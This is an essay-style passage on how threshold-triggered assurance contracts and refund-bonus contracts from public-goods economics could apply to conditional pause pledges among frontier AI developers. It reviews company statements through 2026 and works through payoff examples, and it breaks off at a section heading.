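# Assurance contracts and dominant assurance contracts for frontier AI safety pledges

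## What a threshold-triggered pledge is

An assurance contract is a conditional promise that binds its signatories only if enough other parties sign it too. Crowdfunding is an everyday example. A neighbourhood group that wants to build a playground names a target and a closing date, then asks for contributions. If the contributions reach the target by that date, the group builds the playground; otherwise, everyone gets a refund. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes an example from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, in which ten people would each get $100 of value from a project that costs $800. If each pays $80, each ends up $20 ahead. Because of the refund, a contributor risks only the trouble of signing up, when he could otherwise easily lose $80 on a project that never happens.

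The contract's target, or *threshold*, is the number, share or list of signatories (in crowdfunding, the sum of money) that the pledge needs to take effect. The *trigger* is the moment when the organiser declares that the pledge has met its threshold and the duties begin.

People can promise conduct in the same way. PledgeBank, a website that ran from 2005 to 2015, let users promise to do something if a stated number of strangers promised to do it too. In a version for AI companies, five frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) might receive the same text. Each company that signs promises not to train any model above a stated size for six months, or to release no new model until it meets a stated safety standard. The promise takes effect only if at least four of the five sign before the closing date. If exactly four sign, it binds those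 four but not the fifth.

In late 2026 the real group has more than five companies and no clear boundary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest models. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are close enough that anyone designing a pledge would have to consider them. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, which publish models that anyone can download and run.

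### Free-riding and the fear of acting alone

Economists would call both the playground and the safety pledge *public goods*. They benefit people whether or not those people helped pay for them, and one person's enjoyment doesn't leave less for others. A forum post, *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, applies the term to AI safety without qualification, which is a little too broad. A company that makes its model more reliable keeps much of the benefit, because customers pay for reliability. The public good is the part of the benefit that the company cannot charge for, such as a lower chance of an accident that harms people who aren't its customers.

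Public goods are hard to finance voluntarily. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok retells Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that a decentralised market cannot settle how much of a public good to provide, because each person does better by understating what it is worth to him. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl add in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) that the shortfall grows with the number of people who share the benefit, since a selfish contributor counts only his own portion. By that reasoning, AI developers are a difficult case, because a handful of companies would bear the burden of a delay while most of the people it would make safer are not parties to the pledge.

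This standard account runs together two different reasons for doing nothing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates them with a flood. A river is rising, and the people on the plain can hold it back only with a dike six feet high; any lower and the work goes to waste. Each villager decides whether to help. His own payoffs are these:

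| | The others stay home | The others help |
|---|---|---|
| He stays home | 0 | 950 |
| He helps | −100 | 900 |

Staying home is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is never worse for him than the alternatives, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. If the others help, the dike will stand without him, so he saves himself the digging and gets 950 instead of 900. That is *free-riding*, which in the case of AI means enjoying the result of others' restraint without restraining oneself. If the others stay home, he cannot free-ride. He stays home because he has no assurance that they will help, and without them he would lose 100 on a dike that cannot hold the river.

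Tabarrok distinguishes the assurance problem from the free-rider problem, a distinction he credits to Amartya Sen and David Schmidtz, and uses a thought experiment to show that the first can occur without the second. Every villager refuses on principle to free-ride, but none of them knows this about the others. Each would gladly dig alongside his neighbours but expects to dig alone, so nobody digs and the plain floods.

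Developers face the same two problems, and competition makes both worse. A villager who digs in vain loses his effort, but his neighbours gain nothing from his loss. A developer that delays alone loses customers and staff to the companies that keep training, and the overall risk may hardly fall because those companies have not stopped. A developer that carries on while its rivals hold back gets both the safer world and their customers. The free rider's premium is 50 in the village example, but in a race for a large market it could be far larger relative to the other payoffs.

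An assurance contract addresses the fear of acting alone. In Tabarrok's story, the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike, so the −100 in the table becomes 0. The 950 stays the same unless the mayor requires everyone to take part. In that case each villager is *pivotal*, meaning that his signature decides whether the pledge meets its threshold.

It therefore matters a good deal which of the two reasons is holding a developer back. The company's behaviour does not settle the question, since both reasons lead it to keep training, and its statements do not settle much either. Samuelson expected people to understate how much they want a public good, but a company with critics to answer may be tempted to do the opposite and claim a willingness to stop that nobody can test. Some developers have made public statements of roughly this kind, and they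 may well be sincere. A concrete contract would at least make insincerity harder to keep up, because a company whose only worry was acting alone would have few reasons to refuse a contract that it trusted its rivals to keep, though it could still object to the wording.

### Where the idea came from

The theory also uses the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each party, in which nobody can do better by switching alone. A situation can have several equilibria. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in New York without saying where. Both going to Grand Central is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the Empire State Building. Those two outcomes are about equally good, but in other situations one equilibrium is much worse than another, and people can still end up in it because each expects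 the others to act that way.

Telephones were an early case. A telephone is worth buying only if your friends have one, so the market can settle with nobody buying or with many people buying. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, proposed a government guarantee that works like insurance, as Park (2003) explains in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*. The government promises to compensate buyers if fewer people buy than would in the best equilibrium. Given that promise, people buy without worrying that too few others will, so enough people buy and the government pays nothing. Dybvig contrasts this with Jeffrey Rohlfs's earlier proposal of a discount for early adopters, which costs money even when it works.

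The 1983 contribution was the idea that a promise to pay in the event of failure can prevent the failure. Park's paper starts from a limitation of this idea. The government has to know how strongly people want telephones to set a guaranteed number that buyers will reach. If it knows only the probabilities of different levels of demand, it will sometimes have to pay.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyzes a way to fund public goods without a government. In its example, each resident gives whatever he likes toward a streetlight, and a collector buys the light if the contributions cover the cost and refunds the money if they don't. The paper proves that this arrangement leads to efficient outcomes, once one sets aside equilibria that rest on implausible strategies and assumes that all the residents know what the light is worth to one another. Bagnoli and Lipman called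 the second condition a very strong assumption, although small departures from it do little damage in the one-streetlight case. The result was surprising because the arrangement is so simple. Most earlier schemes for providing public goods efficiently were elaborate and seemed to need a central authority to impose them.

The refund predates Bagnoli and Lipman's work. They mention an office coffee club with the same rule, which they took from a 1984 paper by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal. Tabarrok names E. R. Brubaker, writing in 1975, as an early advocate of assurance contracts for public goods.

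In 1998 Tabarrok added a payment on top of the refund. In his *dominant assurance contract*, the *sponsor*, whoever offers the contract, promises each signatory a *refund bonus* if too few sign. He explains the idea in plain language in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), using the $80 contribution and the $100 benefit. Someone who signs collects the bonus if too few others sign, and pays $80 for something worth $100 to him if his signature completes the group. The signer gains either way, at least where the project needs every signature, so expecting others not to sign is no longer a reason to stay out. Tabarrok compared the bonus to a guarantee of bank deposits, which can stop a run on the bank without anyone drawing on it. He and his co-authors have since argued, in the abstract of *Better Crowdfunding* (on the page *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*), that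 most crowdfunding campaigns fail because the plain contract leaves contributors too much room to miscoordinate.

### Pledging money and pledging conduct

Streetlights and dikes are built with other people's money or labour, while companies delay training by refraining from it. Dybvig and Spatt pointed out that when an activity harms others, people supply a public good by not engaging in it. But a contract that works for donations can fail when the contribution is conduct.

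A crowdfunding platform can collect the money, or an authorisation to charge a card, before anyone knows whether the campaign will succeed. A developer that pledges to pause training for six months cannot hand over the pause in advance. When the pledge is triggered, the organiser therefore holds only a promise, unless the developer has also put down a *deposit*, which is money or another asset that it loses if it breaks the pledge. A deposit gives the organiser some security, but it deters a breach only if the developer would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain from the breach.

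Conduct is also harder to add up than money. In the $800 project, one person's $80 is as good as another's. But six months of restraint by the company with the best model may matter much more than six months by a company a year behind, so counting signatures can be misleading.

A pledge to delay also removes the sponsor's profit. In Tabarrok's model, the sponsor is an entrepreneur who charges every signatory a fee when the contract succeeds, pays for the dike out of the fees and keeps the difference. He risks the bonuses to earn that profit. When developers pledge a delay, there is nothing to build and no fee to collect, so the money for the bonuses has to come from somebody who wants the delay for its own sake.

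A developer's pledge also has to hold for longer than a donor's. A donor has finished once the payment clears, and the playground stays up even if he later changes his mind. A developer has given up nothing when the threshold is met, and it can reconsider on any day of the following six months as it learns more about its finances and its rivals. Telephone adoption is also easier to sustain, since a person who has bought a telephone wants to go on using it as long as his friends do. A developer that has stopped training has a constant reason to resume, and the reason may grow stronger while its competitors remain paused. The pledge therefore needs terms for a signatory that quits partway through, which a crowdfunding campaign can mostly do without.

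The last difference is that a broken promise about conduct may go undetected, whereas a missing payment shows up in the accounts. Anyone can check whether a company published a safety report or released a new model, but a training run takes place inside data centres that the company owns or rents, and outsiders may learn of it months later or never. A pledge to delay releases is therefore easier to police than a pledge to delay training, even if training is what worries the signatories.

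Secrecy lets cheaters escape punishment, and it also brings back the fear of acting alone, which the threshold was supposed to remove. The mayor's announcement works because the villagers can count heads in front of the town hall and see the next morning who is digging. A developer that has already signed but cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped is again unsure whether it is acting alone.

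## What developers have already promised on condition that rivals do the same

Frontier developers have said a lot publicly about what they would do if their rivals slowed down, and about which safeguards they might relax if their rivals did not. None of these statements amounts to a pledge like the one in the five-company example. Anyone drafting such a pledge would still start from their wording, since a company will find it awkward to refuse a sentence it has already published.

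A text is closer to a working contract the more clearly it specifies who the parties are, how many of them must sign, what they must then do, who declares that the contract has been triggered, and what the penalty for a breach is. In the example, four of five named companies must sign, and the signatories must then go six months without a training run above a stated size. The organiser declares the trigger, and a signatory that breaches the contract loses whatever deposit it has put down.

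The form of the condition matters too. A company may promise to do something or merely predict that it will. Its rivals' behaviour may either release it from an existing duty, as in "we will pause unless a rival carries on", or create a new one, as in "we will pause if every rival pauses". These two pledges require the same thing when everyone can see what everyone else is doing. When nobody can see into the rivals' data centres, the "unless" version requires the company to pause until somebody shows that a rival is still training, while the "if" version lets it keep training until somebody shows that every rival has stopped.

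### The Seoul commitments and two release clauses

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, the only Chinese developer. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to define the level of severe risk it would find intolerable. In the extreme, a company that could not keep a model's risks below that level would not develop or deploy the model at all.

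That duty does not depend on rivals, so if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough, it had to stop even if Meta carried on. On paper this is stricter than an assurance contract, since the duty holds from the start. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change in public, and the text sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

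In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires at each level of risk. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

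This condition loosens a duty OpenAI already has, which is to keep its safeguards up. One careless rival is enough to trigger it, whereas a four-of-five threshold would tolerate a single holdout. The clause could even make a joint pledge harder to agree on, because every company that is slow to adopt safeguards gives OpenAI a reason to reconsider its own. But OpenAI tied the condition to a rival's product launch, which outsiders can check.

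Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026 and gave a collective action problem as its main reason. It argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead.

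Here a developer gives the fear of acting alone as its reason for changing its policy. Its claim is stronger than the one in Tabarrok's flood example, where a villager who digs alone harms only himself. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make everyone less safe. If so, a company could refuse to act alone without being selfish, and an assurance contract would suit it well. The argument is also convenient for a company that would rather keep training.

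Anthropic replaced the old promise with one that depends on its position in the race. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". While Anthropic has a significant lead, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If its rivals catch up first, the duty to delay ends. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix with the same title.

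Anthropic's lead clause can also free the company from its commitment, but on different grounds from OpenAI's. It does so if a rival's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, however strong the rival's safeguards are. The clause therefore binds Anthropic when delay would hurt it least and frees it when the race is close, which is when a company most needs to know that its rivals will hold back too.

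### A walkout by researchers

A proposal published in May 2026 was for individual researchers, rather than their employers, to make a conditional pledge. Each would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier companies promised the same. They could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office but refuse to do anything except safety research. The author suggested including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to halt their work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

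This plan is designed as an assurance contract. It would start with a survey of what terms researchers might accept. A website would then collect the pledges and publish a running total for each company, without naming the company, so that signatories could see how close they were to the trigger. The author left open the number of signatures and the number of months, and offered the plan to anyone willing to run it. There was also no safe way to confirm that signatories worked where they said they did.

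A researcher who kept such a pledge might lose his job, and a foreigner on an American H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. If he broke it, he would lose nothing except perhaps the respect of his colleagues. A pledge needs to make breaking it worse for the signer than keeping it, and a researcher has less to put down as a deposit than a company does.

Readers questioned whether a walkout would slow progress. Progress may depend more on computing power and data than on staff, in which case the companies could carry on with fewer people. One commenter used published capability scores to estimate that the developers least likely to cooperate were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long stoppage would achieve little unless people at xAI joined it.

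### Anthropic's June sentence

On 4 June Anthropic published a post about how quickly AI systems were taking over the work of building their successors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, and that its research institute would work with others on what a credible slowdown would require. Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company thought a meaningful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs". It also saw a need for rules on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it, which were most of the terms still missing.

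The company also wrote the sentence that comes closest to an offer, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", if its rivals at the frontier did the same and others could verify it. The Lawfare article describes this as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors do the same.

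Anthropic's wording, "We expect that we would", is a forecast of its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. If its rivals stopped and Anthropic kept training, the forecast would be wrong and people could fairly think less of the company, but it would not have broken its word. "We will" would have given rivals a commitment to hold Anthropic to, which matters to a rival that has to stop first.

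Somebody has to stop first, because the condition concerns what other developers do. Suppose all five companies in the example published Anthropic's sentence and meant it. Each would have a reason to stay paused if all five were already paused, but if all five were training, none would yet have a reason to stop, and they could go on indefinitely without having said anything false. An assurance contract avoids this by making each company's duty depend on the others' signatures, so that all the signatories' duties start on the same day.

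The sentence also doesn't specify a number of developers. "Other developers at or near the frontier" most naturally means all of them, so one holdout would release everyone from the pledge. A critic who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches recalls in *Same Song, New Ticker* that in June he called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This is a fair objection to requiring unanimity, but it would be weaker if the threshold were four out of five.

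Others doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, and that the chief executive wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The sentence alone is not enough to show whether he was right. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had taken a different position, saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

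### Letters, essays and an accord

In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the time Inc. Russia reported on it, 1,178 people had signed, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the United States government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing frontier development if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter. Neither the signatories nor the two companies took on any obligation, so the letter is mainly evidence of how many insiders want slowing down to be an option.

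Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast at about the same time that AI development might have to slow. He thought the hard part was finding a mechanism to do this without letting the largest companies use regulation to shut out competitors, and without looking like collusion between them. In 2023 he had criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

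On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for voluntary slowdowns until developers had shared safety standards. Altman then told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other companies, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026).

The most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did,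 but the limits on progress required the whole industry to take part. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman as replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also supported giving evaluators access. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Amodei had not proposed a limit, a date or a list of names, so Altman and Musk had only a general idea to accept, and the exchange does not count as three of the example's five companies accepting an offer. Plaintiffs have nonetheless built an antitrust suit on the September statements.

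OpenAI also followed Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators. This is a point against conditional pledges of any kind, because Anthropic had committed without a threshold. Amodei explains this kind of matching as a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. That seems plausible for evaluators, who reduce a developer's secrecy and cause some inconvenience. It is much less plausible for a long delay, because a competitor can win customers by not delaying.

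In a prospectus filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its September essay's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter on AI. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, which a false hope in an essay generally does not, so Anthropic had reason to make clear there that the essay was not a plan.

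Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September with President Trump, after the essay and before the prospectus. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman has since said that it also commits the companies to establishing standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

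The signatories are the leading American developers and Nvidia, which chiefly sells chips. They all signed one document on the same day, which makes collecting signatures look less hopeless for a pledge designer. However, the document only sets rules for how the companies supervise themselves. A company can appoint an auditor without losing any of its lead over rivals, so its willingness to do that is weak evidence that it would stop training.

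### The November proposals

On 22 November Pachocki published another essay, this time proposing limits tied to a measure of model intelligence. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) quotes him describing limits "that developers are committed to not crossing" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

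The measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appearing below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a (geometric) average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Pachocki expects further striking abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%.

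Pachocki's proposal defines a developer's duty more clearly than any earlier one, because a company can obey or disobey a rule against training a model that scores below a stated number. But Pachocki did not propose the number. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.7 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt. He also acknowledged that developers' scores are not directly comparable, because they test on different data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its score.

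Microsoft gave the idea some early support. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. The score is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same method of splitting text into tokens. Suleyman also committed Microsoft to sharing its progress on a common test without waiting for anyone else to do so, but the promise did not include a limit.

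Altman endorsed the essay and hoped that the field could agree on common limits. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of levels of model capability. They said they wanted shared standards because OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

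The two men described the assurance problem clearly but did not propose conditional terms. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. This is a preference about an outcome, and a company could hold it through any number of training runs that it believed to be safe. In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposed limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

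Anthropic's statement of the same day is in tension with its June sentence. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This wording has "would" without "we expect", but the condition is now the company's own beliefs instead of its rivals' conduct. Rivals cannot observe those beliefs, and a company under commercial pressure may be slow to revise them.

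The two statements might be compatible. Amodei could think a pause undesirable only because some developers would stay out. If so, a contract that brought them in would change his mind. Zvi asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Until he answers, someone drafting a contract cannot tell whether Anthropic's June sentence still holds. Amodei now prefers legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up. Such a law would need no participation threshold, since it would bind every developer in its jurisdiction.

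### Anthropic's six-week delay

The November essay also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would not begin pretraining its next model in November as planned. It would wait until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

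Anthropic also adopted smaller restraints that did not depend on a rival. It held back the general release of some new models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The share price is poor evidence either way. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day, and the delay was not entirely news. As Tech Trenches noted, the October prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than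 a month.

The same critic objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when training began. That is true of the public, although the prospectus gives some reason to believe the delay was real. Undisclosed dates would be a more serious problem in a joint pledge, because a company that claims to have postponed a run can choose the date from which it counts the delay.

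The delay and OpenAI's pause in September show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop for weeks without any assurance that the others will too, so a pause that short hardly needs a contract. The six months in the five-company example would be roughly four times as long as Anthropic's minimum, and longer than the few months that usually separate the American developers. A company that stopped alone for that long could expect to lose its place, so a threshold might change its decision about a pause of that length.

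### The texts side by side

| Text | Who must join | How many | What duty follows | Who declares the trigger | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-company example | Five named developers | Four | No training above a stated size for six months | The organiser | The deposit, if any |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Nobody else | No threshold | No model whose risks exceed the company's own limit | Each company, for itself | Reputation |
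| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | Nobody; a rival's unsafe release loosens the duty | One rival is enough | Keep safeguards up until then | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Anthropic's lead clause, February 2026 | Nobody; a rival that catches up ends the duty | One rival is enough | Delay as needed while ahead | Anthropic | Reputation |
| Researchers' walkout, May 2026 | Staff at about seven companies | Left open | No capabilities work for a set number of months | A public count on a website | Colleagues' respect |
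| Anthropic's June 2026 sentence | Others "at or near the frontier" | Apparently all | Slow or pause, for an unstated time | Nobody named | Reputation, for a failed forecast |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | The US government | No threshold | None for the signatories | No trigger | Nothing |
| Amodei's limits on progress, September 2026 | Developers in democratic countries | Not stated | Common standards and a slower pace | Not stated | Not stated |
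| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, all signed | No threshold | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | No trigger | Reputation; no court can enforce it |
| OpenAI's common limits, November 2026 | Frontier developers generally | Not stated | Stay within a capability limit until safeguards improve | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Nobody else | No threshold | No pretraining of the next model before January | Anthropic | Reputation |

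As of December 2026, there is no known threshold-triggered pledge among frontier developers. The day after Pachocki's essay, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reported that there was no signed agreement and that no other lab had replied in public. Microsoft's disclosure has since provided a public reply, but not a signed agreement. Developers could have a private or little-noticed arrangement, though a secret pledge would do little to reassure outsiders.

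A drafter could already take much of a contract from these texts. The accord provides a list of American signatories, Pachocki's essay provides a measure on which to base the duty, and Anthropic's June sentence provides a condition that, when met, commits the company to act rather than releasing it from a commitment. The drafter would have to find a penalty for breach elsewhere, because no company has staked anything beyond its reputation.

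Companies that have made their own restraint depend on rivals have always set the threshold at either one rival or all of them. OpenAI's safeguards loosen if a single competitor is careless, Anthropic's duty to delay ends if a single competitor is close, and the June sentence seems to depend on every developer at the frontier. No company has said publicly whether it would stop if four of the five did.

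## When a threshold solves the problem and when it does not

A designer must first work out what each developer gains and loses to tell whether four of the five would be enough. The usual account of the AI race doesn't specify these payoffs. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the employees behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter blamed "intense competitive pressure" for labs' inability to slow down on their own. That pressure is consistent with either of the problems in Tabarrok's flood example. A developer is in a *prisoner's dilemma* if it would free-ride on its rivals' restraint, and in an *assurance game* if it keeps training only because it fears slowing down alone.

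In a simple example, five developers that are alike receive the same pledge, and any developer that signs it honors it. If enough of them comply, every developer gains 10 (in arbitrary units), whether or not it signed. This gain is the developer's own benefit from a safer industry, such as a smaller chance of a disaster that ruins it along with everyone else. Complying costs 4. If too few sign, nobody owes or loses anything.

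### When all five must sign

Suppose the threshold is five. If all five developers sign, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. A developer that refused would save the 4 but lose the 10, because the pledge would fail, so it would end up with 0. Every signature is pivotal, so no developer can free-ride, and all five signing is an equilibrium.

It is also an equilibrium for all five developers to refuse. If the other four refuse, the fifth gets 0 whether it signs or not. This equilibrium seems fragile, since a developer loses nothing by signing and might gain 6. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) finds a similar result for prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players. Under its contracts, a player who defects forfeits slightly more than the most it could gain by defecting. In one example, two prisoners agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years, so neither confesses and nobody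 serves the extra time. If such a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, signing is a dominant strategy.

In practice, signing has drawbacks. Lawyers have to read the contract, and if the pledge fails, a company that signed has shown investors and customers that it was ready to stop. Suppose these drawbacks reduce the developer's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the others sign. Signing then gains it 5.5 if the other four sign and loses it 0.5 if any of them doesn't, while refusing gives it 0 for certain. Signing is no longer dominant, and refusing is safer for a developer that doubts the others will sign.

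It doesn't take extreme doubt. If *p* is the probability that all four rivals sign, signing is worthwhile when 6*p* is more than 0.5, which means when *p* is above one in twelve. That sounds like an easy test to pass, but it takes four companies to pass it. If they decide independently, each must be at least 54% likely to sign, so a developer that sees each rival as a coin toss should refuse. At a signing cost of 2, the figure rises to 76%. (If the companies tend to follow one another, less confidence in each will do.)

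People do not reliably reach the better equilibrium either. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports an experiment in which a threshold turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem of this sort. Coordination often failed, and the thresholds that the experimenters imposed did no good at best and often did harm. The subjects played only once, whereas developers could try again after a failure, though this would require another round of legal work. A refund bonus is another way to address the risk that coordination fails.

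### When four of the five are enough

Lowering the threshold to four protects the pledge from a single holdout, but it brings back free-riding. The table shows one developer's payoff under each rule, including the signing cost of 0.5.

| How many of the other four sign | Threshold of five: it signs | Threshold of five: it refuses | Threshold of four: it signs | Threshold of four: it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
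| Two or fewer | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Three | −0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Four | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |

The problem is in the bottom right-hand corner. Once four developers have signed, the fifth gets the full 10 without complying, so it stays out. All five signing is no longer an equilibrium, because any one of them could withdraw and go from 5.5 to 10. Four signing and one staying out is an equilibrium, and there are five such equilibria, one for each developer that might stay out. Every developer would prefer to be the one that stays out, and they haven't agreed which one it will be. If two hold back, each hoping the other will sign, the pledge fails even though all five wanted it to succeed.

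A threshold of four therefore requires less confidence in rivals than a threshold of five, but it gives a developer that is very confident in them a reason to refuse. Suppose again that a developer gives each rival the same independent chance of signing. With a threshold of five, the developer does better by signing if that chance is above 54%. With a threshold of four, it does better by signing if the chance is between about 32% and 83%. Below that range, the developer expects the pledge to fail. Above that range, it expects the others to reach the threshold without it.

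Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed the general case of yes-or-no contributions of a fixed size. They found that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to contribute, with or without a refund. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, a refund never removes an equilibrium and can add some. In the example with free signing, the refund adds equilibria in which one or two developers sign a pledge that never takes effect and have no reason to withdraw.

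A pledge can fail even when the group has enough to give, because developers differ. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, describe four parties who could contribute 2, 2, 2 and 9 to a project that needs 10. The project needs the fourth party, but that party would give up 9 and get back at most 7.5, half of the total of 15, so it refuses. A developer with the best model may be in the same position, because the others need its signature most and it has the most to lose. Chen and colleagues also prove that determining whether a successful equilibrium exists is computationally hard for large, varied groups, but with five developers a designer can check all 32 combinations of signatures.

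### When the result is worth less than it costs

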